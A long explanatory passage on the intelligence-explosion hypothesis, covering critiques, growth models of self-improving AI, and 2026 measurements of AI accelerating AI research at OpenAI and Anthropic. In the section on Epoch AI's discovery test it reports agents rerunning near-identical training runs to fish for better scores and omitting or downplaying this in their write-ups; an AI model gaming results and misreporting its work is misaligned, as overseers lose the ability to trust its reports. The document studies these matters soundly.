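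Chalmers's idea of an extendible method partly answers More's doubt. People have not redesigned their brains because doing so is very hard. A brain grows from an embryo, nobody can copy it or undo a change to it, and a failed experiment injures somebody. A programmer can copy an AI system, change the copy, test it and delete it if it is worse. This reply works for software that people wrote or trained, but not for every kind of AI. Chalmers concedes that copying a human brain into a computer is not an extendible method by itself, because a more accurate copy is no more intelligent. If the first human-level AI were a copied brain, More's doubt would still apply until someone learned how to improve it.

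People are also already using AI to improve AI. Ord lists cases in which AI has found a more efficient way to multiply matrices (the main calculation in neural networks), written code for new AI systems, and run experiments to improve other systems. He calls these examples minor. They show that AI is helping to improve AI, but not that the improvement is accelerating. A later section covers measurements of the pace.

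More's disagreement with Vinge was about speed. He accepted that one superintelligence should make the next easier to develop, but thought enormous improvements might take years, decades or even centuries. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". Chalmers's timescale allows for years or decades, but not centuries.

Vinge replied to the point about human-level minds by describing a future in which machines never reach that level, which did not really answer it. In that reply he introduced Murphy's Counterpoint, the conjecture that software's effectiveness grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. If true, this would slow an intelligence explosion but not necessarily stop it.

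Suppose a system with an effectiveness of 10 takes ten months to double its hardware, and each doubling adds 1 to its effectiveness. If a system twice as effective works twice as fast, the next doubling takes five months once effectiveness reaches 20. Effectiveness grows by about 1% a month in both cases, which is ordinary exponential growth. The stagnation Vinge described requires hardware itself to stop improving, as it did in his 1993 scenario. Testing whether software behaves like this would require an agreed measure of effectiveness.

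### Thorstad's critique and the replies

Thorstad grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may reach human level. He attacks only the claim about growth, which he takes to be that machine intelligence will accelerate until it is orders of magnitude beyond the human kind. He gives five reasons for doubt:

- The claim is extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence.
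- Good ideas become harder to find. Drug companies got more than forty approved drugs from each billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation.
- One slow step can hold up a whole process. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm without limit, it runs at most ten times as fast.
- Growth runs into physical limits. Transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.
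- Performance rises much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

He also finds a mistake in a well-known argument for explosive growth. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom suggested that AI might get easier to improve as it improves, because hardware and software had kept doubling in power under a roughly constant research effort. But the semiconductor figures show that the effort rose enormously.

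The objection about bottlenecks is sound but limited. A tenfold speed-up would fit ten years of AI progress into one, which most people would consider a drastic change. The last objection again depends on the choice of scale. Thorstad cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains. The study measured performance in chess and Go by Elo rating, a logarithmic scale on which every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten. A program whose rating rises steadily therefore gets exponentially better odds against a fixed opponent. It is correct to describe the program's progress as linear in rating or exponential in odds, and the study can't show which is closer to what people mean by intelligence.

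In *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025), the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Forethought researcher Tom Davidson reply to critics such as Thorstad. They distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one, and argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. For the strong version, they offer evidence on progress in machine learning and a mathematical model of when fast growth would occur. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but AI that improves AI could credibly bring important changes quickly.

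Part of this dispute is about what to call a singularity. Thorstad could accept a burst of progress that ends well short of the orders of magnitude in his definition, and the others could accept that unlimited acceleration is unlikely. They would still disagree about how far and how fast the process would go, which is an empirical question.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of the Kirk-Giannini and Davidson paper objected that running two copies of an AI system is not like hiring two researchers, because the copies bring no new ideas or training. A co-author replied with a thought experiment about Ava, a talented engineer whose employer can duplicate her. The copies could retrain and come up with ideas of their own, while a firm that kept hiring engineers would have to settle for less and less able ones. The reader agreed that a few copies of Ava would be nearly as good as new colleagues,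 but thought a company staffed entirely by Avas would share her blind spots. An AI laboratory could test this by giving the same research problems to ten copies of one model, then to a hundred, and counting how many more the hundred solved.

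## When a feedback loop speeds up without limit

An intelligence explosion might unfold over centuries or within months. Its speed depends on how strongly each gain in capability speeds up the next, and on how long one turn of the loop takes. Most models start with the strength of the feedback and put it into one equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is a system's capability on some scale, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. The constant k sets the overall pace, and the growth exponent p sets the strength of the feedback. If p is 0, better systems improve no faster than worse ones. If p is 1, a system twice as capable improves twice as fast, and if p is 2, it improves four times as fast.

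### Solving the equation

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(p−1). When p is 1, this rate is k, so growth is exponential: A = A₀e^(kt), where A₀ is the starting level. When p is below 1, the rate falls as A rises, and growth is slower than any exponential. When p is above 1, the rate rises with A. Each doubling then takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time.

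To find out when they end, put everything with A in it on one side of the equation and integrate. For any p other than 1, this gives

A^(1−p) = A₀^(1−p) + (1−p)kt

If p is below 1, the right-hand side keeps growing and so does A, without ever running away. With p = 0.5, for instance, A grows roughly as the square of time. If p is above 1, the term (1−p)kt is negative, so the right-hand side shrinks and reaches zero on a definite date. The left-hand side is now A raised to a negative power, which can only fall to zero if A goes to infinity. The date is

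t* = 1/((p−1)kA₀^(p−1))

This is singular growth, meaning that A passes every finite level before t*. Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 0.1 a year, so that growth begins at 10% a year whatever p is. The blow-up then comes after 1/(1 × 0.1) = 10 years if p = 2, and after 1/(0.2 × 0.1) = 50 years if p = 1.2.

| Year | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.2 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2 |
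| 9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 10 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | 13 | infinite since year 10 |
| 40 | 9 | 55 | 3,125 | |
| 49 | 12 | 134 | about 310 million | |

For the first nine years, the values for p = 1.2 stay within 10% of the exponential ones, even though they will reach infinity in a finite time.

Moravec recalled in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) that he was surprised when merely raising the exponent p from 1 to 2 produced a singularity. He then found that any exponent above 1 produces one, but it comes later as p gets closer to 1. In the example above, p = 1.001 puts it 10,000 years away. Knowing that growth is singular is therefore of little use without also knowing p and k.

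Economists derive p from more basic quantities. In a 1995 model, the economist Charles Jones made the growth of ideas depend on the amount of research labour, L:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

The constant δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ measures how strongly added labour raises progress, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, p is 1 − β, which is below 1, so nothing explodes. Ord explains how AI could change this. If A measures how efficiently AI systems use computing power, as in a labour explosion, research labour grows in proportion to A, and the exponent becomes

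p = 1 + λ − β

This is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, meaning the returns ratio λ/β is above 1. The next section covers estimates of that ratio from data on real research.

Exponential growth requires p to be exactly 1, which economists call a knife-edge case. Sandberg describes a paper that nevertheless accepted only this case, on the grounds that p above 1 implies infinite knowledge at some future date, while p below 1 implies that knowledge started from nothing at some past date. Sandberg replies that a model needn't hold for all time. An equation with a singularity may describe the present and the near future well, then stop applying before the singular date.

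### Researchers that run on the chips they improve

Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of AI, modelled a loop of this kind in 1985. In Ord's simplified version, which works like Yudkowsky's speed explosion, the researchers are AIs running on the computers they improve, so successive doublings of computer speed take two years, one year, six months and so on. Each doubling takes half the remaining time, so the infinite series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to exactly 4 years.

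The model in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) is more detailed. It has a research community of size c, partly human and partly artificial, that starts at 1. It spends money on AI at a rate R, and each dollar buys an amount of computing power x:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = ac

The first equation turns money into artificial researchers. The second makes the price of computing fall faster as the community grows. Solomonoff chose the constant a so that the original human community would halve the price every four years. Together the equations give

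dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R

Once c is large, the c² term dominates, so this is the growth equation with p = 2. The community becomes infinite at a date that depends on spending. If R is 1, meaning that a year's spending at the starting price buys as much capacity as the whole human community, this takes about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about eleven years, and with a hundredth about twenty-one and a half. Cutting the budget by a factor of 100 makes the wait less than five times as long, because the community soon grows mainly through cheaper computing.

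Solomonoff guessed that 10,000 machines with the power of a human brain would cost $100 billion in 1985 and $100 million in 2025. His calculation starts in 2025, with spending of $10 million a year, and reaches infinity around 2036. It assumes that somebody has worked out how to program the machines, which he considered the main bottleneck. He didn't take the infinity literally, writing that such results in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid. He still thought the community could grow at least a hundredfold in those eleven years.

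Ord's version assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of research, which was not true of chips. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, which means each two-year doubling needed about 14% more research than the last. At that rate, each doubling would take 57% as long as the one before, instead of 50%, and the series would add up to about 4.7 years instead of four, so the historical rise in difficulty would hardly have delayed the singularity. If each doubling had needed twice as much research as the last, they would all have taken two years, and growth would have been exponential. This calculation leaves out experiments and the building of factories, which don't speed up just because the researchers think faster.

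### Moravec's mixture of people and machines

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999), Moravec separated the contributions of people and computers. He let W stand for the world's knowledge and V for computer speed, and assumed that V = e^W, so that each equal step in knowledge multiplies speed by the same factor. If people work alone at a steady pace, then dW/dt = 1 and V = e^t, an ordinary Moore's law. If computers do all the work, then dW/dt = V and V = −1/t, where t counts up from negative values to a singularity at zero. He thought a mixture was the most realistic case, with dW/dt = 1 + V. The solution is

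V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1)

This curve looks exponential until very late. Suppose people alone would double computer speed every two years. Nine years before the singularity, speed is only about 5% above that trend. Three years before, it is about 55% above, and one year before, it is more than three times the trend. In this model, people would have good data on the early years but little time to act once the departure from the trend became clear.

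Moravec considered V = e^W "surely too optimistic", because new inventions often make old ones obsolete instead of multiplying their effect. He tried weaker assumptions and found the singularity hard to eliminate. If the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge, total computing power grows as W², and the singularity remains. Progress slows to an exponential only when total power grows no faster than W.

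### Kurzweil's double exponential

The inventor Ray Kurzweil is probably the best-known advocate of the singularity, but his model has no mathematical singularity. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001), he plotted how much computing speed a thousand dollars would buy, using data from 49 calculating machines and computers. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He called this a double exponential, meaning that the growth rate grows exponentially.

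To explain the pattern, Kurzweil assumed that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. That gives only ordinary exponential growth. He then added spending on computers, N, which grows exponentially by itself:

dW/dt = cNW

Knowledge now has a percentage growth rate of cN, which rises forever but is finite on every date. Kurzweil's printed solution contains an error. It simplifies to exp(Ct²), as Sandberg's version shows, and the growth rate of that function rises only linearly. The correct solution is a double exponential, as is the separate formula he fitted to the data. In that formula, the doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to a little over one year in 2000 and about four months in 2100, but never reaches zero. Kurzweil wrote that growth rates "remain finite", and used "singularity" for the period when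 progress would look vertical to people living through it.

The model's lack of a singularity depends on the assumption that spending grows at a steady pace, independent of knowledge. Sandberg questions this, since more knowledge would presumably make the economy richer. If spending (N) rises with any positive power of knowledge (W), the exponent on W exceeds 1 and the model produces a singularity.

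### Between exponential and singular growth

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, growth that beats every exponential is always singular. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the equation. He replaces kA^p with any function f(A) that stays positive, and asks how long A takes to climb. Each small rise dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the whole climb to infinity takes

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

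Growth is singular if this integral is finite, which Ord calls the blow-up condition. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) uses the same test, under its older name, the Osgood condition, to identify when a model of self-improving AI cannot blow up.

Some functions grow faster than A but still fail the test. The simplest is f(A) = A log A. The percentage growth rate of A is then log A, which rises by the same amount with every doubling, so the doublings take times roughly in proportion to 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. The sum of these terms grows without limit, though it takes more than 12,000 of them to pass 10. A therefore grows as a double exponential and never becomes infinite. If the logarithm is squared, the times are roughly in proportion to 1, ¼, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Their sum stays below 1.65, so A becomes infinite in a finite time. Moravec had found the same boundary in 2003.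 Other functions are even closer to this boundary, such as A log A log(log A), which gives a triple exponential.

These cases occupy a narrow zone, but Ord can think of one way growth could fall within it. Suppose there are A AI researchers, and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of A because they learn a little from one another's results. Progress is then proportional to A log A. Kurzweil had made a similar argument in 2003, that the value of a network to each user grows with the logarithm of its size. But if ideas got harder to find, or researchers duplicated one another's work, growth could easily drop out of the zone. Ord would have treated the zone as a minor point if he had not gone on to consider how long the feedback takes.

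### The time it takes to go round the loop

A differential equation treats feedback as instantaneous, so progress speeds up the moment A rises, but real feedback has a delay. When a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach it, so the howl builds up in steps. AI systems also improve in steps, because researchers have to design, train and test a new system before it can help with the next one. This can take months. Ord calls the time for one turn of the loop the generation time.

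Suppose that each generation adds A² to its capability, starting from 1. The differential equation dA/dt = A² would reach infinity after one year. If each generation takes a year, capability instead goes

1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442, …

The growth is very fast, but every number in the sequence is finite for any choice of f(A), because only a finite number of generations have passed by any given date and each has added a finite amount. The same holds if generation times can shrink, but not below some minimum.

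For singular growth, infinitely many generations must fit into a finite time. Ord's theorem states that capability grows to a singularity if, and only if, two conditions hold:

- **The Zeno condition**: all the generation times together add up to a finite total.
- **The boundlessness condition**: capability eventually exceeds every level if the generations go on for ever.

The first condition is named after Zeno, the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time. Both conditions hold in Ord's simplified version of Solomonoff's model, because the generation times add up to four years and speed doubles with each generation.

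A process that easily meets one condition but fails the other is not singular. If the nth generation takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A, there is no singularity despite the enormous gains, because the times have an infinite sum. If the nth generation instead takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to A, the process is singular even though the gains keep shrinking, because the times have a finite sum and the gains don't. Ord concludes that singular growth depends much more on shortening each turn of the loop than on increasing the gain from each turn.

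Doubling time can't replace generation time in this test. In the sequence above, the last step multiplies capability by 1,807, which is nearly eleven doublings in a year, or one every 34 days. The doubling time is falling towards zero, so growth is super-exponential, but it is not singular because each generation still takes one year.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, reach a similar result by a different route. They keep a differential equation but make research labour depend on earlier AI systems, because new ones take time to deploy. With no delay and illustrative values that give p = 1.39, capability in their model becomes infinite after about 17 months. Any fixed delay removes the singularity. With a delay of three months, the logarithm of capability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, so a system that had improved 100-fold would have improved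 10,000-fold about half a year later, and 100 million-fold about half a year after that. Their proof assumes that no other part of the feedback is instantaneous, which restricts the mathematics but probably not the conclusion, since every physical process takes some time.

### Solomonoff's example with a floor

In practice, singular growth is very unlikely to run its full course. How much this matters depends on how short a generation can get. In the example where doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, the shortest possible doubling might be a month, because somebody has to make and test the new machines.

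| Doublings completed | Computer speed | Date with no floor | Date with a one-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | month 24 | month 24 |
| 5 | 32 | month 46.5 | month 46.5 |
| 6 | 64 | month 47.25 | month 47.5 |
| 10 | about 1,000 | 34 hours before month 48 | month 51.5 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 2 minutes before month 48 | month 61.5 |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 0.1 seconds before month 48 | month 71.5 |

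A one-month floor on the doubling time makes no difference for almost four years. After that, growth is exponential, with one doubling a month, or a factor of about 4,000 a year. When the original series becomes infinite, computers under this floor are only 64 times as fast as at the start. They still become a billion times as fast within six years, so the floor removes the infinity but delays the billionfold gain by only two years. That gain takes 17 years with a six-month floor and 31 years with a one-year floor. In practice, the length of the floor therefore matters far more than whether growth becomes infinite.

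Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops take decades, such as developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines. Improving the main training run of a large model takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but such fast loops improve only a small part of what makes a better AI researcher, and Ord expects these improvements to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same.

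He sketches a path that he finds plausible, beginning with research by people alone:

1. Capability grows exponentially at the pace of human research.
2. AI takes over more of the work, and generation times fall towards machine speed. The growth rate climbs, so growth is super-exponential.
3. Generation times reach their floor. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
4. Capability nears some ceiling, and the curve flattens into an S.

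Growth returns to exponential in the third phase only if each generation improves on the last by about the same percentage. If the percentage kept rising, as in the sequence that ran from 1 to 3,263,442, growth would stay super-exponential even with a fixed generation time. If each generation only added a fixed amount, growth would become linear. The floor rules out a singularity in all three cases but doesn't determine which of them happens.

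Ord thinks the absence of a singularity would not make the process safe. If AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, a decade of progress would happen every year.

### Infinities that do no harm

Chalmers admitted that his argument works on some scales of intelligence and fails on others. Singular growth depends less on the choice of scale. If A goes to infinity by some date, so does log A, so people who disagree about whether A or log A measures intelligence will still agree about the singularity. They may disagree about whether growth is super-exponential, because taking the logarithm can change that.

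Other changes of scale can make an infinity disappear. Suppose that an AI system fails at 10% of its tasks, and engineers reduce the failure rate by one percentage point a month. The average number of tasks per failure rises from 10 at the start to 20 after five months and 100 after nine. After ten months the system never fails, so the number is infinite. This growth fits the growth equation exactly, with p = 2 and k = 0.01 a month, but the success rate has only risen in a straight line from 90% to 100%.

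Ord makes this point with the mean time between failures, a common engineering measure. He compares it to the edge of a black hole, where the physicist Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description contained an infinity. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came only from the choice of coordinates, while the one at the centre did not.

The same caution applies to a popular measure of AI progress. The research group METR measures the length of a task by the time a skilled person needs for it, and estimates how long tasks can get before AI systems fail at them too often. If this time horizon became infinite, the systems would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work in METR's tests, but they would not be infinitely intelligent. They might still learn slowly from new experience or lack creativity, and other systems might do the same work with far less computing power.

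### What a finite record can prove

Suppose a laboratory's systems improve by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, capability grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), which is finite on every date. But anyone who assumed that capability, A, follows the equation dA/dt = kA^p would conclude from the same three months that p is above 1 and that a singularity is coming.

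More data would not solve the problem, because whether a system blows up depends on how its progress scales with A all the way to infinity. A system whose progress follows A² until A reaches a billion, and follows A from then on, would look singular for as long as anyone is likely to measure it, but it would never blow up. Another that follows the square root of A up to a billion and A² after that would look sluggish at first and then blow up. Ord still counts returns above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and returns below 1 as some evidence against, but he argues that neither can settle the matter unless we already know the form of the equation.

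Even then, noise is a serious obstacle. Li and colleagues studied an observer with unrealistic advantages, who sees every improvement as it arrives, knows the starting pace, and only has to decide whether growth is steady or accelerating at one exact rate. The improvements arrive at random, and the observer may be wrong at most 5% of the time. In their example, capability starts out doubling about every four and a half months, again with p = 1.39. If each improvement adds 1%, the observer needs to see 130 of them, which takes less than seven months and leaves about ten before capability in the model becomes infinite. If each improvement doubles capability, the observer needs only nine, but they take about 17 months on average and leave less than two.

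The blow-up date is uncertain in this model. If each improvement doubles capability, the date has a 90% chance of falling between about 10 and 32 months from the start. As the date approaches, the uncertainty shrinks in months but not as a fraction of the time left, because a few large, randomly timed improvements always account for most of the remaining wait.

Not knowing p makes forecasting harder still. The date depends on 1/(p−1), which is enormous when p is barely above 1. Li and colleagues show that if values arbitrarily close to 1 are possible, the average waiting time is infinite, even for someone certain a singularity will come. With one illustrative spread of values for p, if the model blows up at all, it has an even chance of doing so within about 17 months and a 7% chance of taking more than ten years.

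Generation times are easier to observe than p, since a laboratory knows when it started and finished training each model. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report these times. If they fell steadily, that would show the loop was speeding up, and if they stopped falling, that would give an early sign of how short they can get.

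## How far AI now speeds up AI research

Whether software can speed up its own improvement depends on the two exponents in Jones's research equation, dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β), where A is the efficiency of AI software and L is research labour.

The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. Two researchers may try the same idea or spend time keeping each other informed, so doubling the staff rarely doubles progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling the staff raises progress by 52%. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, then each time software becomes twice as efficient, the percentage improvement that the same staff can make in a year falls by 29%.

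Human researchers can therefore maintain a steady pace only if their numbers keep growing. The number of AI researchers grows in proportion to efficiency A, so each doubling of A multiplies the pace by 2^λ, while the harder problems divide it by 2^β. Progress speeds up only if the returns ratio λ/β is above 1. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, the ratio is 1.2 and each doubling makes progress about 7% faster. With β at 0.75, the ratio is 0.8 and each doubling makes progress about 10% slower.

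### Estimates of the returns ratio

The ratio λ/β is easier to estimate than either exponent. If efficiency and research labour both grow at steady rates, the added labour must exactly offset the added difficulty, and λ/β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of labour.

Semiconductor research grew eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, doubling about every ten years, while the number of components on a chip doubled every two. The ratio is therefore about five doublings in components for each doubling in research. That is far above 1, but a new chip design has no effect until somebody builds a factory to make it. Assessing a software-only loop, in which the stock of chips stays fixed and only the programs improve, requires a separate estimate for software.

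In 2024 Besiroglu, Erdil and Ho of the research group Epoch AI estimated the ratio for several kinds of software, including about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, drew on such estimates and concluded that the feedback could plausibly overcome diminishing returns.

These numbers are uncertain because nobody knows how much research effort went into a field, so economists use stand-ins such as the number of people publishing in it. Computing power also grew quickly in the same years. If some of the progress in computer vision came from bigger experiments, crediting it all to researchers makes the ratio too high. The ratio could also be too low, because a measure of efficiency misses improvements that make AI systems more capable without making them cheaper to run.

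In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) modeled how far a software-only loop might go. They assumed a starting ratio between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and a ceiling on software efficiency. They estimated about a 60% chance that the loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. These estimates mostly reflect their chosen input ranges, and the same model would give much lower probabilities if the ratio started below 1.

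A 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues, which Ord discusses, covers AI that does research as well as a human does. It measures only the AI's computational efficiency, so it doesn't need a scale for intelligence. The *AI Futures Model* (2026), from the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, separates coding from "research taste", the judgment of which experiments are worth running. The distinction is useful because a system with better taste learns more from the same number of experiments. But taste is much harder to measure than coding, and so far there is little data on how quickly it improves.

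### Whether chips for experiments would stop the loop

Labour is the only research input in the test of whether λ/β exceeds 1. Researchers also need chips for their experiments, and a million AI researchers sharing enough chips for a thousand might spend most of their time waiting to use them.

How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. If labour and computing power count equally, research input is the square root of L × C, where L is labour and C is the number of chips available for experiments. With C fixed, doubling the labour would raise research input by only 41%, and the loop would accelerate only if λ/β were above 2. The estimate of 1.4 for computer vision would fall short. If researchers need labour and chips in fixed proportions, extra AI labour soon adds nothing, and the loop can't accelerate at any value of λ/β.

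In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how easily research labour can replace computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If this measure, called the elasticity of substitution, is below 1, the scarce input eventually limits output. Their basic model gave 2.58, which means labour could readily replace computing power. With the same data, a second model, which assumed that the most informative experiments get bigger as the leading AI systems do, gave −0.10, which in practice means labour can't replace computing power at all.

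People who expect the loop to work can answer the simple version of the objection, because more efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If A doubles, researchers can train a model of a given standard with half the chips, so they can run twice as many such experiments on the same hardware, and the threshold for λ/β returns to 1. But this works only if experiments on small models are a good guide to large ones, and the dispute is largely about how good a guide they are. If a new technique shows its value only in the largest models, each test still takes up a large part of the hardware, however efficient the software has become.

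In an essay on the intelligence explosion for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate relies on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise. They think experiments are now the best way to get more evidence. An obvious one would be to give similar research teams very different numbers of chips and compare what they discover.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company restricted work on its Astra models in August 2026 for security reasons. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but use for other models rose enough to make up about 85% of the drop. Researchers evidently had other work ready for the freed chips, which is a little evidence that chips are scarce. It doesn't show how much useful research they would have done with more chips. OpenAI calls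 computing power a "gating factor" that may become more important as other obstacles shrink.

### What agents do at OpenAI

OpenAI's September report gives one of the most detailed accounts of how an AI laboratory uses AI. By mid-August 2026, agents in the research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total was smaller than the humans'. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges outsiders.

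Those figures measure how much researchers use AI, which may be a poor guide to how much it helps them. Success rates are more informative, and OpenAI published newer ones in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). In October, agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to serve models. The median researcher's use had reached a cost of $2,400 a day, and the heaviest users' had reached $23,000.

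The doubling from 23% to 46% in seven months has at least two weaknesses as a measure of progress. For the September figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge outcomes and counted only tasks whose results it could establish, which probably favours work that is easy to check. Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents, so the figures understate the improvement if researchers assigned harder tasks as the agents improved, and overstate it if they learned which tasks to avoid assigning.

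In the six months before the September report, people still intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. People set the priorities, judged the results and decided which systems to train at full scale.

These leftover jobs limit the gain. If a researcher spends half her week coding and gets agents that produce code eight times as fast, she gets 1.8 times as much done, assuming every project still needs the same mix of coding and other work. She may do better by choosing projects that need a lot of code. Under a standard economic formula for such shifts, her output is multiplied by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. If every colleague gains as much and λ is 0.6, the laboratory progresses 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast, before allowing for any shortage of chips. OpenAI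 likewise warned that the overall pace of research would probably lag behind its measures of agent activity.

### Tests of whether AI can make discoveries

A loop without people would need AI systems that can decide what to try as well as carry it out. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of this. The test gives an AI agent the problem that a recent paper solved, and the agent runs on a model whose training ended before the paper appeared. The paper used here introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method by which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each agent had 3,000 hours of graphics chip time, no internet access and a strong existing method to beat.

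OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. Its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared scores after similar amounts of time. Even that gain seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did not improve on the existing method.

Both agents made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its own at all. Misleading reports like these also slow research, because a person has to check every result before anyone can build on it.

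Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the paper in training and still didn't match it, which suggests that thinking of the idea was only part of the difficulty. Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the published method. Fable 5.1 tried the method and gave up after several failed experiments.

The comparison is harsh on AI in one respect, because Epoch AI chose a paper that had succeeded, and many human teams with the same budget would also have failed to match it. The comparison also covers only one problem, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since. Owen and Bye say that progress has been exceptionally fast and that models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

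*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) used a different method, giving agents two research questions from unpublished studies. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had run those studies rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that most tests of AI research ability cover narrow tasks where success is easy to verify, so high scores may overstate how close agents are to replacing researchers. Two case studies are a very small sample, but they agree with OpenAI's figures about which work the agents do well.

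### Anthropic's pace of improvement

Another approach is to measure how fast a company's models improve instead of looking at individual tasks. METR tried this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models' performance on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

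The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR thought Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

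METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not explain the change. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up, which would mean that AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. METR based this guess on interviews and internal data, because nobody can observe the same year without AI. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life".

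Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which an economist would want when estimating λ/β. METR took no payment from Anthropic.

Anthropic had been more cautious in a public report in August, which described a significant speed-up from AI that fell short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of that report. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure, but Anthropic's safety policy uses a factor of two in its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold requires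 overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with automation as a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic said that it "may imminently" do so.

### Whether the speed-up feeds on itself

One would expect a large increase in staff to double the pace of progress. If AI systems add twice as much research labour as the human researchers supply, the total triples, and with λ at 0.6 progress becomes 1.9 times as fast. This result does not depend on β, so the speed-up at Anthropic is compatible with a returns ratio above or below 1.

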